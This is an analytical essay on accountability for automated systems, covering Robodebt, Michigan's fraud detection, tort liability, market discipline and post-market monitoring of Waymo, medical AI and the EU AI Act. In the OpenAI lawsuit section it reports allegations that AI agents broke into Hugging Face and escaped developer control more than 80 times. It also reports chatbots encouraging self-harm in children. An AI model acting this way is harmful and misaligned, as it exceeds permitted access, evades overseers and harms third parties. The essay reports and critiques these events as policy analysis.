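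The agency sent claimants it suspected of fraud a questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. It often sent the questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, then treated silence as evidence of fraud. Claimants had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a mistaken finding of a $1,000 overpayment could lead to a bill for $5,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

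The agency reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and found that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong. A later and larger review put the error rate at 85% for 40,195 findings made by the computer alone and 44% for 22,589 in which an employee had taken part. Findings that involved an employee were wrong about half as often, but that error rate was still high enough to make employee involvement a very poor safeguard. Together the two groups contained about 44,000 false accusations.

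The penalties went into a state fund, so the public accounts recorded money from false accusations as income. Claimants spent years in court over whether they could sue the state for damages, until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, in addition to earlier refunds. That would be about $450 per false finding, and some of the people affected had gone bankrupt.

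Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake on a larger scale. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. Anyone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have cheated. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from several years earlier.

The reported error rate of 20% covered people who had managed to explain the mismatch. It greatly understated the share of demands that were wrong, because averaging could not prove a debt, and so every debt that rested on averaging alone had no legal basis. By the time the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had conceded that it had no legal basis for about A$1.76 billion of demands against some 433,000 people.

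Even the government lost money on Robodebt. Officials had forecast savings of about A$4.8 billion. The Royal Commission calculated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, including winding it up, which left taxpayers A$565 million worse off. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. None of these figures includes a value for the distress, or for the suicides that bereaved families told the Commission about.

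Supporters of automation could fairly reply that both schemes fail a proper benefit-cost test, so neither is evidence against the method. But the agencies that made the forecasts stood to gain from the savings, and they left out claimants' losses. Claimants had no say in the design and little chance of correcting it once the letters arrived. A test that relies on the operator's own estimates gives outsiders a standard for judging the system, but no way to detect errors or force a correction.

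### Harms without a price

Even an honest analyst may miss harms that are difficult to measure. Analysts can use wages to value saved staff hours, but nobody records the damage a false accusation does to someone's marriage. Leaving out a harm because it is hard to price has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found a similar imbalance in government. They analysed all 18 reports that US state committees on AI had published. The reports called for a balanced approach, but they emphasised benefits over risks across economic sectors and discussed the risks only briefly. The paper also cites research that warns against treating a system's abilities as benefits. For example, a tool that maps a whole forest fire may help planners far away, but not a field worker who already knows the ground.

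Adding up dollars also treats a loss of $1,000 as equally bad for everyone, though it may cost a rich person a weekend away and an unemployed person the rent. Analysts can correct for this. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to judging public projects, describes a weight based on income:

weight = (median income ÷ the person's income)^1.3

A pound lost by someone with half the median income then counts as about £2.46. At that weight, a fraud system that wrongly took £1.5 million from poor claimants and saved taxpayers on median incomes £2 million would fail the test, despite an unweighted gain of £500,000.

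### The dispute over extreme losses

Weighing benefits against costs is hardest when the possible loss is the end of humanity, which philosophers call an existential risk. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the American law professor John McGinnis argued against regulating AI to prevent such a loss. He considers the danger speculative and the benefits of advanced AI large, and he doubts that governments could enforce limits on rivals abroad. He would prefer that governments support research on making AI safe.

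Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, take the opposite view. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and that most experts who warn about it do not call it likely. But they argue that international law still requires states to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that where harm may be serious and irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing it. They connect this to the right to life in human rights law.

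A simple sum shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that regulation would delay it by one year. The delay costs a million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than:

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

Anyone who thinks that a year of preparation reduces the risk from, say, 2% to 1.9% should support the delay, since that is a reduction of one chance in 1,000. McGinnis's point about enforcement affects this estimate, because if a ban in one country only moves the work to another, the delay may leave the risk unchanged or even raise it. Druzin and colleagues partly answer this by arguing for an international obligation, but that would not reduce the risk either if states ignored it.

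The figure of one in 8,000 counts only people alive now. Counting future generations would lower it greatly, and then even a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice. Critics see this as a flaw in the method, because the answer then depends on a probability that nobody can measure. But that uncertainty is a poor reason to ignore the risk, because leaving it out of the calculation treats it as zero, which is also an estimate and has less support than most.

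Expected values are also a better guide to repeated decisions than to final ones. An insurer that takes thousands of small, independent bets will end up close to the average, so it should care about the average. A species that loses a bet that could end in extinction has no later bets to help it recover. This supports more caution than the expected value alone would justify, although people who die waiting for a medicine cannot recover either.

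### Refusing to count is also a choice

An authority with a limited budget puts a price on a life whether or not it writes the figure down, though many people find the idea offensive. If it refuses to pay $5 million for a crash barrier that would save one life, it has valued that life at less than $5 million. If it then spends $50 million on a more popular measure that also saves one life, it has given up nine more lives that similar barriers could have saved for the same money.

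The same reasoning applies to a regulator who keeps a safer car off the road. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) replied that the safety benefits of automation were still speculative. The reduction in injuries is no longer speculative for Waymo's cars, and anyone who opposes the cars now has to explain why the injuries they prevent should count for less than the ones they cause.

This defence supports counting all the benefits and harms, including the harms that operators prefer to leave out. If officials in Canberra had weighed a realistic error rate and the claimants' losses against the forecast savings, they would have had good reason to stop Robodebt before sending the first letter. Since 1981 American presidents have required federal agencies to analyse the benefits and costs of major regulations, and outsiders can usually read and dispute the analysis before a rule takes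 effect. A company that deploys an AI system generally has no such duty, and it can claim that the benefits outweigh the errors without showing how it reached that conclusion.

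## The argument that competition will punish bad systems

Many people think the need to sell its product will keep a company's errors in check, even if the company keeps its benefit-cost analysis private. If a system makes too many mistakes, customers switch to a rival, the seller has to cut its price, its reputation suffers and injured people sue. To avoid these losses, the company invests in reliability even if no official tells it to. The argument depends only on the market pushing the error rate down, so it can hold even if today's rate is intolerable.

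Competition often does punish bad systems. Suppose a company sells accounting software to 10,000 firms at $500 a year, and the program sometimes gets sales tax wrong. The firms find out when the tax office writes to them, and a fifth of them switch to a competitor. The company loses $1 million a year in revenue, so it will readily spend $300,000 to fix the error. A regulator would probably have taken longer and would not have known where in the program to look.

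The example works because it meets four conditions, and many uses of AI fail at least one of them:

- Buyers can tell good systems from bad ones. An employer that uses hiring software sees how the people it hired turn out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done.
- Buyers suffer from the errors. When hiring software wrongly rejects someone, most of the harm falls on the applicant, who is neither the seller nor the buyer. Economists call such a harm an externality.
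- Buyers can leave. The Australians whom Robodebt accused could not take their claims to another benefits agency.
- The company survives long enough, and has enough money, to pay for the harm.

### Akerlof's market for used cars

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 article "The Market for 'Lemons'", named after the American slang for bad used cars, analyzes what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore change hands. But only the owner knows what a particular car is worth, so all cars sell at the same price.

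If that price is $10,000, the owners of the better half keep their cars. The cars on sale are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, more owners withdraw, and the average car on sale is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. In general:

value to a buyer of the average car on sale = 1.5 × (price ÷ 2) = 0.75 × price

The average car is always worth less than its price, so the market collapses, although every sale would have made both sides better off.

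AI companies choose how much to spend on testing, unlike the car owners in Akerlof's model, who cannot change the quality of their cars. If hospitals cannot tell a program that misses 5% of tumours from one that misses 10%, they will pay the same for both. The more careful company then cannot recover what it spent on testing, and competition on price favours the worse program.

Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee works because only the maker of a good product can offer it cheaply. A company that promises $100 for every wrong answer would pay $1,000 per thousand answers if its system errs 1% of the time, and $5,000 if it errs 5%. But customers can claim the money only for errors they discover, and in their terms of use, chatbot companies generally disclaim responsibility for accuracy.

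### Cruise

The robotaxi company Cruise looks like a clear case of the market punishing an unsafe product. In a San Francisco crash in October 2023, one of its cars dragged a trapped pedestrian 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour while trying to pull over, according to The Drive. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion in the company since 2016.

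In between, most of the action against Cruise came from a public authority. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise's staff the day after the crash. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that the staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It wrote in the suspension order that the omission hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe. InsideEVs reported that the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an earlier crash with a fire engine.

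Passengers could hardly have punished Cruise after one of its cars dragged someone, because they did not know about it. The victim was not a customer, so she could not have switched to a competitor either.

Reputation did matter once the facts were public. To "earn public trust", Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days after the suspension, although nobody there had ordered it to (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). But it had kept them running for three weeks after the crash, and stopped them only after the regulator revealed the dragging.

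GM (2024) said it was leaving the robotaxi business because of the time and resources the business would need. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) quotes a second reason, an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Neither reason is about safety, but safety and competition are connected here. Waymo, which had the better crash record, kept growing after the regulator stopped Cruise's cars, and the market then made it unattractive to bring them back.

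Without that market pressure, Cruise would have faced only trivial penalties. Its criminal fine for giving federal officials a false report about the crash was $500,000, one 20,000th of what GM had invested.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too. Their suits accused it of giving children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. The company settled five cases early in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

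The lawsuits led the company to add messages directing users to mental health resources and to stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. These were real corrections made without a new law, but they came after children had died.

The bankruptcy is much weaker evidence that markets punish harm. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but the operational problems alone would probably have bankrupted it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media reported from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it was losing money before paying salaries and legal fees. Koebler (2026),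 in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also reports that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court notice in which state attorneys general said that more than 20 million people a month were still using Character.AI. The attorneys general alleged that the company had marketed its bots as harmless entertainment while knowing that they posed serious safety risks. If that is true, parents choosing an app for their children could not judge its safety, which mattered most.

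Bankruptcy also weakens the threat of damages, because a start-up that expects either to grow very fast or to fail has little reason to fear a judgment it could not pay. Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and families who have not settled must now compete with its other creditors. Its founders had already returned to Google, and the chief executive it hired to improve its reputation on safety had moved to Disney.

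### The verdict against Tesla

Tesla can afford to pay. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

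In August 2025 a federal jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports the appeal.

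Benavides and Angulo had not bought a Tesla and could not have protected themselves by choosing another car. A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm to such people, and so give it a reason to prevent the harm, but only if it expects to lose often enough. Economists therefore say that damages should be:

damages = harm ÷ probability that the company has to pay

If a company pays for only one in five of the injuries it causes, each payment needs to be five times the harm, or the company may find it cheaper to injure people than to take care.

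The dispute over Tesla's punitive damages is partly about that probability. Tesla's total bill is about 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be the right amount if the company had to pay for about 18% of such harm. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. With that limit, the bill would be about $170 million, or four times Tesla's share, which would be the right amount if the company had to pay for 25% of such harm.

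Florida courts base punitive damages on how badly the defendant behaved, not on this formula. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to justify them, and that the jury gave the driver 67% of the blame. The three states add that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Some evidence supports this. In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs went with more product innovation in American industry, and very high costs with less.

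Outsiders cannot easily find out how often or how much Tesla pays. The company won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, but many other suits over its automation have ended without a trial. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla has settled several more since the Florida verdict, including a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a fatal collision with a fire engine. Confidential settlements compensate victims but keep the evidence from future buyers.

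Evidence was hard to get even in the Florida case. According to Electrek, the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Buyers of the cars have also struggled in court. In October 2026 an appeals court broke up a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about whether its cars could drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on the company's website. Each customer can still sue alone, but few will pay a lawyer to recover the price of a software option.

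The $243 million verdict equals roughly one day of Tesla's sales, and it came more than six years after the crash. Its main effect may be to raise the amount Tesla has to offer in later settlements.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General also sued OpenAI over harm to outsiders, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). These accusations correspond to two of the conditions for market discipline. Customers cannot see quality if a company misleads them about safety, and they do not bear the harm if its experiments damage other people's computers.

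The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that other businesses and internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

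Customers could not count those incidents, and most of them lost nothing in the attack, so they had little reason to leave. Even the state says it could not get the full list. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If an attorney general with legal powers cannot find out how often a company's systems fail, a shopper comparing chatbots cannot either.

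### When competition lowers standards

Customers can easily see whether a model is faster, cheaper or better at writing code, but not how carefully its developer tested it. A company that delays a release for more testing therefore loses sales it can measure and gains safety that few buyers notice, so competition can make systems less safe.

The largest developers have made allowance for this pressure in their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which set out how the company would handle severe risks, allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The public announcement is useful because it lets outsiders know about the change, but OpenAI itself decides whether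 the conditions are met.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may be less safe. That could well be true of any single company, but every rival can reason the same way, and then none of them pauses, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did.

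Competition has not removed all restraint. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. The doubts came from staff who had seen the models, which customers have never used.

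*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that these dynamics would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies took no further measures. With practical countermeasures, the estimate fell to 10% or less. These figures are average opinions, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that experts think policy can change the race.

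Rules may even help the companies that have to follow them. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general-purpose system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can add to the safety of the final product, and they share the revenue. In a simple version with invented numbers, revenue is four times the product's final safety and each company gets half, so:

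company's profit = 2 × final safety − (its own contribution)²

| Rule | Developer adds | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Final product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| Developer must add 1.1 and final product must reach 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without a rule, each company stops adding safety at 1, because it pays the whole cost of any further safety and gets only half the revenue. A weak rule for the second company alone makes the product less safe, because the developer can add nothing, knowing that the law will force the second company to reach 1.6. Rules for both raise safety and both companies' profits, since each company knows that the other will do its share.

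The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which favors the market. If customers cannot tell how safe a product is, or if the harm falls on someone else, revenue does not depend on safety and neither company has a commercial reason to make its product safer.

### Which errors investors punish

Share prices are another test of the argument, since they fall when investors expect a company to lose customers or pay damages. In November 2021 the American property company Zillow announced that it would stop buying homes at prices its software helped set. The software had overestimated what the homes would sell for, and Zillow wrote off $304 million in one quarter. Its shares fell by about 25% in a day. Zillow owned the overpriced homes, so it discovered the errors quickly and bore most of their cost.

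Investors can also react strongly to an error that harms nobody. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a false statement about which telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Microsoft had just announced an AI search engine, so investors were probably less worried about the error itself than about Google falling behind. A fall like that gives a company a reason to avoid embarrassing errors, but also to release its next product sooner.

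Economists have studied many more cases outside AI, and these point to a more regular pattern. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo examined British financial firms whose regulators had announced penalties for misconduct. When the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, the firms' shares lost nearly nine times as much value as the penalties could explain, presumably because people no longer trusted them. The shares showed no such extra loss when the misconduct had harmed third parties. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found much the same for American companies that broke environmental laws, whose shares fell by about as much as their legal penalties.

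If AI companies follow this pattern, markets will punish errors that cost the buyer money and are soon discovered, like those in the accounting software or Zillow's price estimates. Markets will do much less to protect pedestrians, rejected job applicants and people wrongly accused of fraud, unless a court or regulator makes the company pay. The market penalty for harming outsiders will be roughly as large as the legal one, so companies that expect no legal penalty will have little reason to fear losing customers.

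## The argument that regulators are watching

A regulator can act against a company that isn't losing customers, so it can help people the market does not protect, such as pedestrians and rejected job applicants. Many defenders of imperfect AI therefore want regulators to allow systems into use early and monitor them closely, instead of requiring proof of safety first.

One good reason to release first and monitor afterwards is that some faults are too rare for a test to find. Suppose a self-driving car makes a certain dangerous mistake once in a million miles. A test of 100,000 miles has a 90% chance of missing it, and a test of a million miles still has a 37% chance. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the fleet would make the mistake about twice a week. Another reason is that real streets contain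 situations that nobody thought to test.

Correction can also be quicker. When an ordinary car has a defect, its owner usually has to take it to a garage, and many never do. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can change the software in all of them within two weeks, whereas a police officer who fines a motorist corrects only that motorist's driving.

The argument still depends on someone outside the company detecting the errors, judging them and forcing a correction. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a fair test, because the fault was simple and broke the law, and the company publishes more safety data than any competitor.

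### Who noticed the cars passing school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document lists "Media Reports" as the prompt and no reports from the manufacturer.

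Waymo had broken no federal reporting rule, because the rule covers crashes and the car had hit nothing. When a Waymo did hit a child, near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The child had minor injuries.

Most of the other evidence came from Austin, Texas. The school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November 2025 those cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) describes one in which the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

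Waymo was also monitoring its cars. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident, and says the company's field monitoring found it. In October Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and worked out why. Waymo therefore detected the problem fairly well, but outsiders detected it only because someone in Atlanta had filmed a car and Austin had bought cameras for another purpose. A city without such footage would have had very little to send NHTSA.

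### What the December 2025 recall covered

Waymo designs its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking it.

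This supports the case for monitoring after release, because Waymo's testing missed the fault and real use exposed it within weeks. But it also shows that a good record doesn't guarantee that new software will be safe. Waymo's cars had covered more than 100 million miles before the new software gave thousands of them the same fault at almost the same time.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had updated them all between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall on 10 December, so no car had to be brought in for the fix. The filing made the fault and the remedy public and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check. Waymo also reported in the filing that it knew of 12 related citations and that no collisions had occurred.

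Before choosing a recall, Waymo's internal safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Austin's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, compared with 24 by Waymo cars between August 2025 and mid-January 2026. Waymo said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

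Testing that claim requires knowing how many times each group met a stopped bus. An opinion article, School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, instead counted vehicles, and found that one in 263 ordinary vehicles around Austin had passed a bus illegally, compared with one in four Waymos. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi works all day while most private cars are parked. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo had encountered a stopped school bus. Outsiders need that figure to calculate an error rate from the violations they can count.

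### The remote worker who answered "No"

On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin district that software updates were in place. The district then recorded five more violations, which show that the assurance was premature but are weak evidence that the update failed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, and some cars did not get the new software until the 17th.

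Later violations are harder to explain away. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and two or three more violations followed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them, examined one from 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives its preliminary findings:

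1. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on a four-lane Austin street.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance worker, asking whether this was "a school bus with active signals".
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the car behind followed.

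Nobody was hit. Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, which partly supports Waymo's comparison with people. But the Waymo had stopped and sent a request for help, then went ahead because a remote worker gave the wrong answer. The recall had dealt with cars that moved off because their software classified them as being in the way. Fixing that would not stop a remote worker from misreading a picture, so a regulator who checked only the recalled software would have missed this cause.

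### Why NHTSA opened a recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall has worked. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date on which Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the remedy failed.

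Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This reply is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the incidents after the fix may all have happened between November and March. If so, the first fix was inadequate and later changes solved the problem. The dates and total number of incidents would show whether this is what happened, but NHTSA treats the totals as confidential.

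Eight months without a citation is good evidence of compliance in Austin, where every bus has a camera, although the period includes the summer holidays. It is much weaker evidence of compliance in cities where few buses have cameras. Someone must also review the video and send it on before a citation is issued, so some violations may go uncited.

The district had sought a quicker correction in November 2025, when it demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools made a similar request. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026), and a school district has no power to force it to comply.

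Waymo had a reasonable objection to so broad a ban, which would have covered about eight hours of the day, including both rush hours, and sent passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. But narrower limits were possible, and Waymo has accepted such limits for other faults. When its software might drive cars into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a full remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). When cars might enter closed construction zones on motorways, it restricted motorway driving, according to another NHTSA notice. It could also have kept its cars off streets with bus stops at times when buses used them.

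### What federal crash data cannot show

Even when a fault leads to crashes, the federal data are a poor way to track it. The reporting rule exists mainly to help NHTSA track defects and enforce recalls, but it also provides the only national data on self-driving car crashes. Companies must report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drove or how many of those miles had a human driver on board.

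NHTSA therefore cannot tell whether a company's crashes rose because its cars became more dangerous or only because they drove more. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", although his institute had just found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

Requiring every company to report its monthly mileage, broken down by city and by whether the car had a driver, would remove most of this problem at very little expense. Mileage reports would not have revealed the school bus fault. To detect that, NHTSA would need reports of serious traffic violations as well as crashes. California already requires some reports of violations. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company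 has to send the notice to the DMV.

### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medical devices before they go on sale, so it does not rely on monitoring alone, but the check is often light. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This usually requires no clinical trial. The older product may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so a long chain of devices can reach hospitals without anyone having measured their effects on patients.

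After clearance, the manufacturer must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors.

These rules work better for a pump that stops than for software that overlooks a tumour. If the radiologist overlooks the tumour too, nobody knows of an error until the cancer appears, perhaps two years later, and even then someone has to go back to the old scan and suspect the software. Not every miss is a malfunction, either, because a program that the manufacturer describes as finding 90% of cancers is performing as specified when it misses the other 10%.

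A gradual decline is even harder to see. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, and a new scanner makes its software miss 15% of cancers instead of 10%. The number missed rises from six to nine. Three more late diagnoses over two years would hardly stand out, even though the miss rate has risen by half. The Swedish MASAI trial could count the cancers that screening missed because researchers followed every woman. Adverse-event reports include only the cases that someone recognises and reports.

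In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's database of such reports for about 950 AI devices. They found the system insufficient for assessing whether these devices are safe and effective. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The others may have worked well, or they may have caused harm that nobody traced to them.

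In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial.

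A recall means that someone found a fault and the manufacturer acted on it, so these figures partly support releasing first and correcting afterwards. They also suggest that trials before release would have found some of the faults while exposing fewer patients to them. The figures don't show how many of the other 890 devices have faults that nobody has found. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, or may have more users to notice faults, and the study had no data on use that could show which explanation is right.

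The FDA has strong powers to correct problems with devices, including ordering a recall when a device could cause serious harm. Its main difficulty is detecting them, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act tries to make companies look for errors as well as report them. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for post-market monitoring and actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. An employer or benefits agency that uses the system may supply some of the data.

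Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it has established a link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permitted date depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
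| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, and the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn. The definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination by a hiring system could qualify, although it would never appear in an American crash or injury report. Near misses do not count, so a European rule of this kind would have treated the school buses much as the American one did.

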